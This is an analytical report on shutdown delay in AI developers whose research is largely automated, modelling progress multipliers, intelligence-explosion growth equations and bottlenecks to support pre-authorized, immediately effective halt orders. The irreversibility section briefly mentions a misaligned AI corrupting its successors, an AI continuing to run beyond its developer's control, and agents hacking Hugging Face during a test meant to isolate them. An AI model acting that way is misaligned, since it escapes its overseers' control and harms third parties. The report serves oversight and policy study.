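# The cost of shutdown delay when AI systems perform most AI research

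## The argument, its premises and its terms

AI developers now use their own models to do AI research. The models write code, run experiments and help build their replacements. If that research became dangerous, someone would have to decide to halt it, and some time would pass before it stopped. That interval is the shutdown delay. How much it matters depends on how fast the research is going.

Take a developer whose research advances 30 times faster than it did at some earlier baseline pace. On Monday morning its board decides to halt. The engineers need until Thursday morning to bring everything to a standstill. Three days have passed on the calendar, but at 30 times the baseline pace they hold as much progress as 90 days used to. The board made its decision on what it knew about Monday's systems, and what it has on its hands by Thursday may be a quarter of a year further on. (Nobody has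 measured a developer at 30 times any baseline. The number is there to make the multiplication easy.)

Cases like this one suggest a general argument for preparing halts ahead of time. It has four premises:

1. *Conversion.* The equivalent progress made during a shutdown delay, meaning the progress stated as the time it would take at the baseline pace, grows with the progress multiplier.
2. *Speed.* The multiplier could become large.
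3. *Irreversibility.* Progress made after the decision to halt does harm that a later stop does not undo.
4. *Slow stopping.* Stopping takes days unless someone has prepared for it.

Therefore, some orders to halt should have their authorization in advance and take effect at once.

Conversion is close to arithmetic if the pace holds steady over the three days. Speed is a forecast, and a modest one as worded, because it is only about what could happen. Slow stopping is a claim about engineering and institutions, and people can make it false by changing them. If the developer could stop everything in ten minutes, a multiplier of 30 would make those ten minutes equivalent to five hours, and the board would have little to worry about.

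The argument depends most on Irreversibility, the premise that some of what happens during the delay can't be undone. If the extra 90 days of progress did nothing until someone chose to use it, the board could lock it away on Thursday and be hardly worse off than on Monday. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways the delay might have irreversible effects. A misaligned AI system (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) could corrupt the development of its successors, and a capable one might keep running outside its developer's computers, where an order to the developer no longer reaches it. Agents have already left their intended confines once, in 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that should have isolated them.

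Even someone who grants all four premises can resist the conclusion. The premises cover the harm from stopping late but not the harm from stopping wrongly, and an order that takes effect at once does so even if the alarm is false or the issuer has bad motives. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that legislation moves very slowly compared with AI, but he grants that it is usually best for governments not to use their grave powers hastily. Chan, Winter and colleagues worry that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. So the argument has an unstated fifth premise, that for some halts the harm avoided outweighs the harm from errors and abuse. This is why the conclusion covers only some orders.

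Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, come close to the conclusion. They argue that progress during a sharp acceleration would outpace normal policymaking, so governments must prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They suggest, among other things, developing options for pausing specific AI research workloads. They leave open whether such a pause should bind a company that is still contesting it.

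The argument addresses an older problem, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. An order with terms settled beforehand is meant as a compromise, since people decide early but act only when a trigger occurs. How well the order works therefore depends on how well the trigger works.

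### Halts, delays and multipliers

In this report, a *halt* means that a developer stops its AI research, including its internal use of trained models as researchers. A halt does not have to affect the models the developer sells to customers.

*Shutdown delay* runs from the decision to halt until the research has stopped. *Response time* starts earlier, at the first sign of danger, so it also includes detection and decision. Suppose that staff at the developer above need a week to notice that something is wrong and the board needs another two days to decide. With the three-day shutdown delay, the response time is twelve days. At 30 times the baseline pace, that is 360 days of equivalent progress, only a quarter of which falls within the shutdown delay. Authorizing a halt in advance can remove much of the two days of deliberation. Making the order effective immediately can remove whatever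 part of the last three days is spent arguing about whether to comply, but neither measure shortens the week it takes to notice the problem.

The conclusion combines two features, and an order can have one without the other. A *pre-authorized order* is one whose issuer, trigger and content were settled before the emergency. An *immediately effective order* binds on delivery and stays in force while its target contests it. A law could give a regulator a ready-made halt order but let the company appeal before complying, and a minister could improvise an order overnight that binds at once. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of how far the company has automated its own work, lists what a credible pause has to specify: what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also describes a pause by a single company as achievable immediately, but the contrast is with a pause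 that several countries would have to negotiate and verify, so this is weak evidence about how many hours or days stopping would take.

An *automated researcher* is an AI system that does AI research tasks a human researcher would otherwise do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them, and analysing the results. A system may do one of these well and another badly. The term therefore covers everything from an assistant that writes the code for someone else's experiment to a system that carries a project from start to finish.

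The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster AI research advances than at a stated baseline pace, with experiments and training included. If a model writes code a hundred times faster than a person but then waits a week for an experiment to finish, the multiplier has to include that week. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, illustrates the gap between individual productivity and overall progress. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the company's best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, while the company's benchmark scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The second number is much nearer to a progress multiplier. At that rate, a three-day delay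 allows a little under six days of progress at the baseline pace. That is little reason to change the law, and the argument is about what happens if the multiplier keeps growing.

One way AI research might speed up is through a *software intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI-made software improvements on a roughly fixed stock of chips. As Chan, Winter and colleagues describe it, AI systems get better and faster at AI research, which has the effect of enlarging the research workforce. That workforce then produces still better AI systems, which enlarge it again. Better chips could drive a similar loop, but manufacturing and construction take years, whereas a developer can put an improved model to work on research almost immediately. The same researchers calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, so that three days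 would bring about as much progress as a month did before. This assumes full automation, returns to research that stay at their central estimates, and no other bottleneck.

A multiplier that rose to 30 and stayed there would be enough to cause the board's problem on Thursday, so the argument does not depend on an explosion. An explosion would make the problem worse, because the multiplier would keep rising during the delay and 90 days would be an underestimate.

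### Why stopping a training run is not enough

Stopping a training run, which is what people tend to imagine when they think of stopping AI research, does not stop models that have already been trained. Training makes a model by using a large number of chips to adjust the numbers inside it (its weights) over weeks or months until it performs well. The finished model is a file, which the developer can load onto other chips to run as many copies as those chips allow. The copies need no further training to keep running.

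Suppose an order stops training and nothing else. The developer's finished models keep writing code, working out better training methods and building tools that let existing models do more. When the order lifts, the developer resumes training with better methods. An order that covers only the large initial runs leaves out even more because, as Bengio and colleagues observe, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training.

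The models that matter most here may also be ones that nobody outside the company has used. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organization that developed it. They expected the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies, where automating AI research would be a prime use, and thought some might never be released. Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 fits this description fairly well. According to The Indian Express, the models behind its acceleration were unreleased, and three of them had finished training between July and October. A November order stopping every training run at the company could have left all three in use.

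Anthropic has recently taken separate measures to slow the training of its models and their use in research. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company has delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, and has adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help to improve the next one. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* adds that it has postponed the internal deployment of a frontier model. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes principles for legislation that include a speed limit on AI improving itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that this would mean a longer wait, possibly 60 to 90 days.

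These waits come before a model starts on research, and none of them stops a model that has already started. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. A halt in the sense used here would have to reach the models already at work, so someone has to know where they are running and what they are doing.

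### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. If anything, the figure is low as a count of lines, because the company cannot attribute every line and some of the remainder was auto-generated rather than written by a person.

Writing code is only part of research, so a closer measure is the share of research and development work that Claude "leads", Anthropic's term for completing the work autonomously with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to the September post by Anthropic that Chan, Winter and colleagues cite. In its September post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined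 research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities. OpenAI next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The developers produced all of these figures themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost wholly dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work for the 26% figure. METR (2026) found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report gave little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. Outside review is of limited help when the company controls what the reviewers may publish. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority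 of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the ground that the details could help others to go faster, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also conceded that it is hard to say exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

The share of the work that AI does also doesn't convert directly into a productivity multiplier. According to a guess in a 2025 post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, engineers whose AI tools write 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because the tools make it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company says this number almost certainly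 overstates the true productivity gain.

People at these companies still mostly pick the problems, judge which results to trust and drop the lines of work that are going nowhere. Anthropic tested a small part of this by asking its models for the next step at moments taken from real research sessions. Where the researcher had gone on a detour, its best model's suggestion beat the human choice 64% of the time (with another Claude model as the judge). Where the researcher's own move was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. That is some way from research without people, but on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus that it had met its own safety-policy threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic based this determination on its overall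 rate of progress and the models it expects to have, and not on what it has observed from current ones.

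## How a day of delay becomes weeks of research

Suppose the developer has measured its multiplier correctly, and the multiplier stays put while the engineers shut everything down. If research runs at m times the baseline pace and the shutdown delay lasts τ days, the equivalent progress made during the delay is

m · τ days.

The board's three days at 30 times the baseline pace are one cell of a larger table:

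| Shutdown delay | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 6 hours | 2.5 days | 7.5 days | 12.5 days |
| 3 days | 3 days | 30 days | 90 days | 150 days |
| 14 days | 14 days | 140 days | 420 days | 700 days |

Stopping in six hours rather than two weeks prevents less than two weeks of progress at the baseline pace, but almost two years' worth at 50 times that pace. A developer that could previously take two weeks to complete a shutdown would have to finish in under seven hours at the faster pace to allow no more progress than before.

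A multiplier can only be interpreted if its baseline is known. The multiplier of 1.9 for Anthropic's benchmark scores, for instance, takes the pace before October 2025 as 1. If the company's research now sped up tenfold, the multiplier would be 10 relative to today's pace and 19 relative to the pace before October 2025. A three-day delay could then be correctly described as 30 days of progress or as 57, for the same amount of research.

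A real order may also leave something running, and then the delay is responsible for only part of the product. Call the pace that remains after the halt m′. Had the order taken effect at once, the developer would still have made m′ · τ days of progress over the same period, so the cost of the delay is

(m − m′) · τ days.

If the order halts research completely, m′ is zero and the cost of the board's delay is the full 90 days. If staff may keep working without AI help, at roughly the baseline pace, m′ is 1 and the cost is 87 days. The formula gives weaker orders a lower cost of delay. For example, if an order stops training runs but leaves trained models doing research at 20 times the baseline pace, the cost is only 30 days. It is lower because research continues at 20 equivalent days per day even after the order has taken full effect. A low cost of delay is therefore reassuring only if m′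 is also low.

### A delay budget

People planning for a halt will usually want the calculation the other way round. They choose a limit L on the equivalent progress they could tolerate after the decision, and work out how long the shutdown may take:

longest delay = L / m.

If some research may continue, m − m′ replaces m. At m = 50, a limit of 7 equivalent days allows a delay of 0.14 days, or about 3.4 hours. The same limit allows 5.6 hours at m = 30 and nearly 17 hours at m = 10. At m = 1.9, the figure from Anthropic's benchmark scores, it allows 3.7 days.

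Everything between the decision and the end of the last process has to fit into those 3.4 hours: reaching the people with the right access, working out which jobs count as research, shutting them down and checking that they stay down. If one of those people is asleep, the delay in reaching them may use up all of that time.

The limit is a judgement about how far the systems can move beyond the ones people have examined before that examination is of little use. The budget is also only as accurate as the estimate of m. A developer that believes m is 10 when it is 30 will plan for a 17-hour delay and allow three weeks of progress instead of one.

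### Research that speeds up during the shutdown

All of this assumes that the pace of research stays constant until the shutdown. In a software intelligence explosion, the simple product would be too low, by an amount that depends on the model of growth. Chan and colleagues present such a model in the supplement to their paper, using an equation from the economics of innovation. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had already used a simple model of this kind for AI research on a fixed stock of chips.

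Let A stand for the quality of the developer's software, so that doubling A means, roughly, getting the same work out of half the computing power. Let E be the effective amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. Below 1, it less than doubles the speed because researchers partly get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves. If β is above zero and the number of researchers is fixed, each successive 1% improvement takes longer than the last.

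Chan and colleagues then assume that AI systems do all of the research. When the software becomes twice as efficient to run, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Better training methods might instead yield more capable researchers and no more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that this raises E in proportion too, and they call the assumption potentially questionable. Either way, the equation becomes

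dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β),

where c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, g = c · A^(λ−β). Everything now turns on the difference λ − β, or θ for short. If θ is positive, better software makes research faster. If it is negative, ideas become harder to find more quickly than the workforce can make up for, and research slows down.

Chan and colleagues average the central estimates for three branches of AI from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The averages are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so θ is 0.39. Each doubling of A raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, citing *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which used 1,324 benchmark scores to place 179 models on a single scale of capability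 and estimated the rate of software progress from the result.

The second doubling therefore takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6, and the ninth about two weeks. For the pace to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, which is about 8.5. Chan and colleagues add up nine doublings to avoid a fractional one:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

After that, a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. By then, the software would be more than 350 times as efficient on the same chips as it was at the start. Chan and colleagues accept that progress must eventually run into computational and physical limits, and that it is uncertain how far off those are.

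A shutdown lasts days rather than months, so the delay calculation needs the pace from one day to the next. Since g = c · A^θ, the growth rate g itself grows at θ times the rate at which A does, and A grows at rate g. Hence dg/dt = θ · g². If g₀ is the growth rate at the moment of the decision, the solution is

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − θ · g₀ · t).

The area under this curve is the progress made during the delay, counted in proportional gains in A. It differs from the simple product by a factor of

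−ln(1 − x) / x, where x = θ · g₀ · τ.

A developer already working at ten times today's pace has a doubling time of 13.7 days, a tenth of today's 4.5 months (about 137 days), so g₀ is about 5.1% a day. Over a 7-day delay, x is 0.14 and the factor is 1.08, so acceleration adds about 8%, turning 70 equivalent days into 75. Over 30 days, it adds about 50%, turning 300 equivalent days into about 450, and by the last day research is running at nearly 25 times today's pace.

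Chan and colleagues do not calculate these percentages, which follow from their paper's parameters. They also use the 4.5 months slightly differently, as the length of a first doubling during which research is already speeding up. On that definition, the initial pace is about 12% slower, and the additions become 7% and 41%.

Because g₀ is m times today's growth rate, x depends on the multiplier and the delay only through their product, m · τ, which therefore determines the size of the correction. The correction is about 5% at 50 equivalent days and 10% at 90, so the board would face about 99 days of progress by Thursday. At 420 equivalent days, it more than doubles the total. It matters little for tight budgets, shortening the 3.4 hours by less than two minutes.

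The largest entry in the table, 14 days at 50 times the pace, has no corrected value because the denominator in the formula for g(t) reaches zero after about ten days, when the growth rate becomes infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that this happens whenever the power of A in the growth equation exceeds 1, and is not sure that anyone in the field believes a real system would behave this way. The curve can still fit for a while, just as an exponential fits the early growth of a population that later runs out of room.

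Acceleration also doesn't have to end in an infinity. Ord points out that if dA/dt were proportional to A · log(A), growth would eventually overtake every exponential, but A would still be finite on every date. A power of A is a convenient form for the equation, but nobody has shown that it is the right one. The equation is therefore no use for estimating the effect of a two-week delay at 50 times the baseline pace, and the table should list 700 days with a warning.

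### How much the answer depends on the parameters

Chan and colleagues leave chips and data out of the equation for simplicity, although researchers need computing power to test their ideas and data to train models on. To gauge roughly how much leaving out chips matters, Ho and Whitfill guess that a frontier company spends about two-thirds of its research money on computing power and a third on researchers. If adding researchers without adding chips brings only a third of the benefit, all their estimates fall below the level at which research accelerates. In the equation above, λ drops from 1.40 to about 0.47 and θ turns negative. A developer that starts at ten times today's pace then slows down during the delay and completes about 220 equivalent days of research in a month instead of 300.

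Researchers have not settled how far labour can substitute for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline analysis, they found that the two are substitutes, but the result did not hold in a second version that accounted for the size of the largest models.

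Even if we set aside chips and data, the central numbers are uncertain. Whether research accelerates or slows depends on the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Research accelerates if r is above 1. Chan and colleagues report 90% credible intervals for r in three branches of AI: 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models.

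Only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1, and that result may depend on how research effort is measured. Ho and Whitfill counted published papers in the field, which misses ideas from elsewhere. Language models use residual connections, for example, which owe much to work on computer vision. They think such spillovers may make the true returns higher than their estimates. But when they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, the growth rates they give imply an r of about 0.96, before allowing for a shortage of chips.

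Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, relies mainly on the rate of decline in the computing power needed to run a model at a given level of performance. That seems the better measure, because it determines how many automated researchers the chips can run. The central estimate of the returns, r, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AI systems to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, and both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability because the data are so noisy. If r is 1.07 and β stays at 1.01, the tenfold rise takes about seven years rather than a year and a half.

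A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord and Tadepalli both present λ as at most 1, reasoning that people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Lowering λ to 1 and β in proportion leaves their ratio, r, unchanged. But the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between the two exponents, so θ falls from 0.39 to 0.28.

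Estimates of today's pace also vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3, so the figure Chan and colleagues use is at the fast end of that range. Forethought chose about 6 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates ranging from 1.5-fold growth a year for small models (a doubling every 20 months) to tenfold a year for the whole development process (a doubling every 3.6 months). If the first doubling takes 8.4 months, the 17 months become 32.

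Three days at 30 times the starting pace equal 90 days at that pace, whichever of these estimates is right. But the efficiency gained in those 90 days depends on the estimate. The software becomes about 1.6 times as efficient if efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, but only about 1.3 times as efficient if it doubles every 8.4 months.

For a developer that starts at ten times today's pace, changing one assumption at a time gives the following totals in equivalent days (all of them arithmetic on the published figures):

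| Assumption | 7-day delay | 30-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| Constant pace | 70 | 300 |
| Parameters of Chan and colleagues | 75 | 454 |
| Same returns, but λ = 1 | 74 | 390 |
| Efficiency now doubles every 8.4 months | 73 | 361 |
| Returns of 1.07, as in Tadepalli | 71 | 317 |
| Extra labour brings a third of the benefit | 64 | 219 |

For a week's delay, every estimate in the table is within 10% of the simple product. For a month's delay, the estimates differ by a factor of two. Even the 10% may understate the uncertainty, because every row except the top one uses the same family of equations. Chan and colleagues note that economists have checked such models against growth of a few per cent a year, but the developer in the table is growing at about 5% a day.

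For short delays, a mistake about the multiplier would distort the estimate much more than a mistake about acceleration. The multiplier is easy to get wrong because the growth model's tenfold pace applies only to software progress, whereas AI systems have also been improving because developers train them on more and more chips. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in the length of task that AI systems can complete. If software progress sped up tenfold while the supply of chips grew as before, overall progress would be only about five times as fast (0.46 × 10 + 0.54). A three-day delay would then equal about 15 days of progress at the earlier pace, rather than the 30 days calculated from the software multiplier alone.

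The 17 months are counted from full automation. In the equation, research starts at today's pace at that point, with no initial jump from the arrival of a much larger workforce. Forethought expects such a jump, which would bring the tenfold pace sooner. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback already is, while people still do part of the work. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9%, though they see signs that the figure has been rising.

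## Whether fast AI researchers in many copies make research that much faster

The estimated cost of a shutdown delay depends on the progress multiplier, which is how much faster research advances. An AI system can think faster than a person, and a developer can run many copies at once. Multiplying the speed by the number of copies gives the total research labour, which can be enormous. It is easy to mistake this total for the progress multiplier, which also depends on how long experiments take.

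Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider a developer that has just automated all of its AI research. They assume that 30 copies of an AI system replace each human researcher, and that each copy is as capable as the person it replaces but thinks 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but their central guess is that software progress becomes only eight times as fast. They also attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to the growing supply of chips, so if that supply stops growing, overall AI progress would be four times as fast as it has been recently.

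These differences are large enough to ruin a delay calculation. The board's three days come to very different totals depending on which figure someone multiplies them by:

| Quantity | Times the earlier level | Three days multiplied by it |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking speed of one copy | 30 | 90 days |
| Copies per human researcher | 30 | 90 days |
| Total research labour | 900 | 7.4 years |
| Pace of software progress | 8 | 24 days |
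| Pace of all AI progress, with a fixed stock of chips | 4 | 12 days |

Only the bottom row gives the equivalent progress that the board has to worry about. The board assumed that progress would be 30 times as fast, which is a much stronger assumption than assuming that the copies think 30 times as fast.

### How 900 times the labour becomes eight times the pace

Davidson and Houlden arrive at eight by comparing several rough methods. One is a simple economic model in which software progress depends equally on labour and on the computing power available for experiments. If computing power stays fixed, the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore multiplies the pace by √30, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many copies multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because the copies duplicate some of each other's work. Together, the two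 changes make software progress about 15 times as fast.

Another estimate comes from five AI researchers, who guessed that automation of this kind would speed up AI progress by a factor of between 2 and 20. The geometric mean was 5, which corresponds to 10 for software alone. When they estimated the gains one source at a time (such as fewer bugs or more use of small experiments), their answers implied a factor of 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a range from 2 to 32, with 8 in the middle, partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements by the time automation is complete. At the bottom of that range, with no new chips, AI progress would be no faster than it has been recently.

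In their simulation, the pace starts at a factor of eight, then rises or falls with the returns to research, and eventually slows as the software approaches its limits. They put the chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year at about 60%, and the chance of at least ten years at about 20%. Within four months, the chances are about 40% for three years of progress and 10% for ten.

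Ten years in four months is 30 times the recent pace. So if Davidson and Houlden are right, a developer that automates all its research has roughly a one-in-ten chance of averaging the board's multiplier for four months. They think sustaining it for a whole year would take a major paradigm shift. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers. The simulation also leaves out pauses for people to understand the AI systems' work or check that it is safe, so the simulated developer moves faster than a careful one would.

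### How many researchers the chips could run

Davidson and Houlden chose the figure of 900 to have something definite to work with. Chan and colleagues instead estimate how much research labour one developer's existing chips could supply. OpenAI has enough computing power for running models to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues treat 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. The chips could therefore do the work of

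10^13 / (5 × 10^5) = 2 × 10^7,

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a day's research could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, which gives a range from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier companies currently employ thousands.

Nobody has this workforce yet. The estimate assumes AI systems that match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's models. It also counts all the chips OpenAI uses to run its models, including those that serve customers, so a company that kept half of them for its products would have half as many AI researchers. The benchmark tasks are also short and well specified. A project that takes a person a month may need far more than 30 times the tokens of a one-day task, because it includes working out what the task is.

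The total also doesn't specify how much of the labour comes from speed and how much from numbers. Twenty million researchers could mean 20 million copies that each do a day's work in a day, or about 670,000 copies that each do 30 days' work. The difference matters if speed adds more than numbers do, as in the square-root model. Suppose the developer had 2,000 human researchers, so that the AI workforce multiplies its labour by 10,000. Software progress would be 10,000^0.3, or about 16, times as fast if the whole increase came from extra copies, and 100 times as fast if it all came from speed.

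A hundredfold uncertainty about the size of the AI workforce becomes only a fourfold uncertainty about the pace of software progress. With extra copies alone, 2 million researchers would make progress about 8 times as fast, and 200 million about 32 times as fast. This calculation combines one paper's workforce estimates with another's model, and neither set of researchers has made it. It also extrapolates the model a long way. Chan and colleagues warn that such equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

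### Where extra labour stops helping

If the design of one experiment depends on the result of another, a million more researchers cannot design it before the result comes in. They can prepare for several possible results, but much of that preparation will be wasted. Faster thinking helps more, because it shortens every step that consists of thinking. Better thinking may help even more. Chan and colleagues suggest that even a very large number of mediocre researchers might be unable to replace one genius. If so, counting researchers understates the value of a more capable system.

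A shortage of chips for experiments is harder to overcome. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a developer multiplies its research labour by 900 without adding chips, each unit of labour has 1/900 as much computing power for experiments as before.

How much this limits the speedup depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The square-root model sets it at 1, so extra labour always helps, but by less and less. If the elasticity is close to 0, labour and chips are useful only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. A firm that hires 900 times as many drivers for the same taxis won't carry many more passengers.

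Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity is above 1, which would make the speed-up larger than 15. But if experiments have to grow along with the largest models, their estimate is about 0 and the speed-up almost disappears. They acknowledge that their data on research computing and wages are limited, and they hope to run randomized trials.

A good reply to the pessimistic version is that researchers already extrapolate from small experiments to large models, and automated researchers might find ways to do it better. Chan and colleagues make this point, but they also allow that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at the frontier. If experiments have to keep up with frontier training, making them more efficient wouldn't end the shortage, because the same improvement makes frontier training more efficient in the same proportion.

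Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a critique from 2025, argues that chips are so scarce at the leading companies that managers are unlikely to give automated researchers billions of dollars' worth of them. OpenAI has since moved some way toward doing so. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. OpenAI's announcement gives only the share's growth, so the share itself could still be small. If it becomes large, the automated researchers will compete with their own experiments for chips.

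Tasks that AI systems cannot do also limit how much faster research gets. Suppose people still have to do a tenth of the work on a project, measured by the time it used to take, and AI systems do the rest instantly. If the tasks must be done one after another, a 100-day project now takes ten days, and using faster AI systems or more of them cannot raise the multiplier above 10. To reach 30, AI systems would have to take over about 97% of the work. Time spent waiting for a person's approval counts towards the other 3%.

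Cunningham and colleagues describe the same effect in the algorithms themselves. If training depends on two equally expensive processes and AI systems can improve only one of them, they can cut the total cost by at most half. For this reason, they expect growth spurts in which AI progress accelerates until most of the remaining cost comes from the part that AI cannot improve.

It isn't clear which research tasks will remain hard for AI systems. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Interconnects expected judgement to be the main obstacle, because much of research consists of exploring data and committing to a large training run on a hunch, whereas AI systems do best when success is easy to score. That now looks less certain, because Chan and colleagues cite a study in which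 AI systems were sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work.

In Tadepalli's model, each improvement in the technology also reduces the proportion of tasks that only people can do, so those tasks limit progress only if the proportion falls too slowly. Chan and colleagues say that there are no data on which tasks will remain difficult or how much they would limit progress. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of chips for experiments, so a developer's researchers could still have to wait for results even if it automated every task in the model.

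### When improvements arrive in rounds

Training a new frontier model takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), though Chan and colleagues say a run can take longer. Automated researchers could shorten the run by making training more efficient. But if they use a tenfold efficiency gain to cut a 90-day run to nine days, the resulting model will be no better than the one the 90-day run would have produced without the gain. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusions held in a variant of their simulation where part of the progress goes into shortening training. Developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained, which takes much less time, but nobody knows how far either method can go.

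The length of these cycles is central to Ord's account of intelligence explosions. He calls it the *generation time*, the time for one round of the loop in which AI systems produce improved successors that join the research. Developing a new way to print chips would take decades, while developing a better pretraining method takes months, and an agent might redesign the software around itself in seconds. Ord expects the very short loops to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

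He also thinks it very unlikely that generation times can fall to zero. If they have some minimum above zero, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so AI capabilities stay finite, whereas in the growth equation they reach infinity after ten days at 50 times today's pace. Progress could still be extremely fast. If every round multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would eventually become exponential, at a rate set by the shortest achievable round.

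Ord writes about growth rather than shutdowns, but when progress comes in rounds, the effect of a shutdown delay depends on whether a new model arrives during it. Suppose a developer works at ten times the baseline pace and puts a better model to work on its research every 30 days, so that each new model embodies 300 equivalent days of progress. If a three-day shutdown begins at a random moment, there is a 90% chance that no new model arrives before it ends. In that case, the delay makes no difference, measured by the models in use. In the other 10% of cases, a new model starts work before the shutdown is complete, and the board has to deal with a model 300 equivalent days ahead of the one it knew.

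The average of these outcomes is 30 equivalent days, exactly what multiplying the delay by the pace gives. So the simple product is correct on average and wrong every time. (Work in progress also moves forward in mid-round, and a half-trained model is three days closer to completion.)

Shorter rounds spread the effects of delay more evenly. If the same developer introduced a smaller improvement every week, each would represent 70 equivalent days, and a three-day delay would have about a 43% chance of including one. Two developers with the same multiplier can therefore face quite different risks from a delay, which is another reason to take up Ord's suggestion that companies might have to report their generation times.

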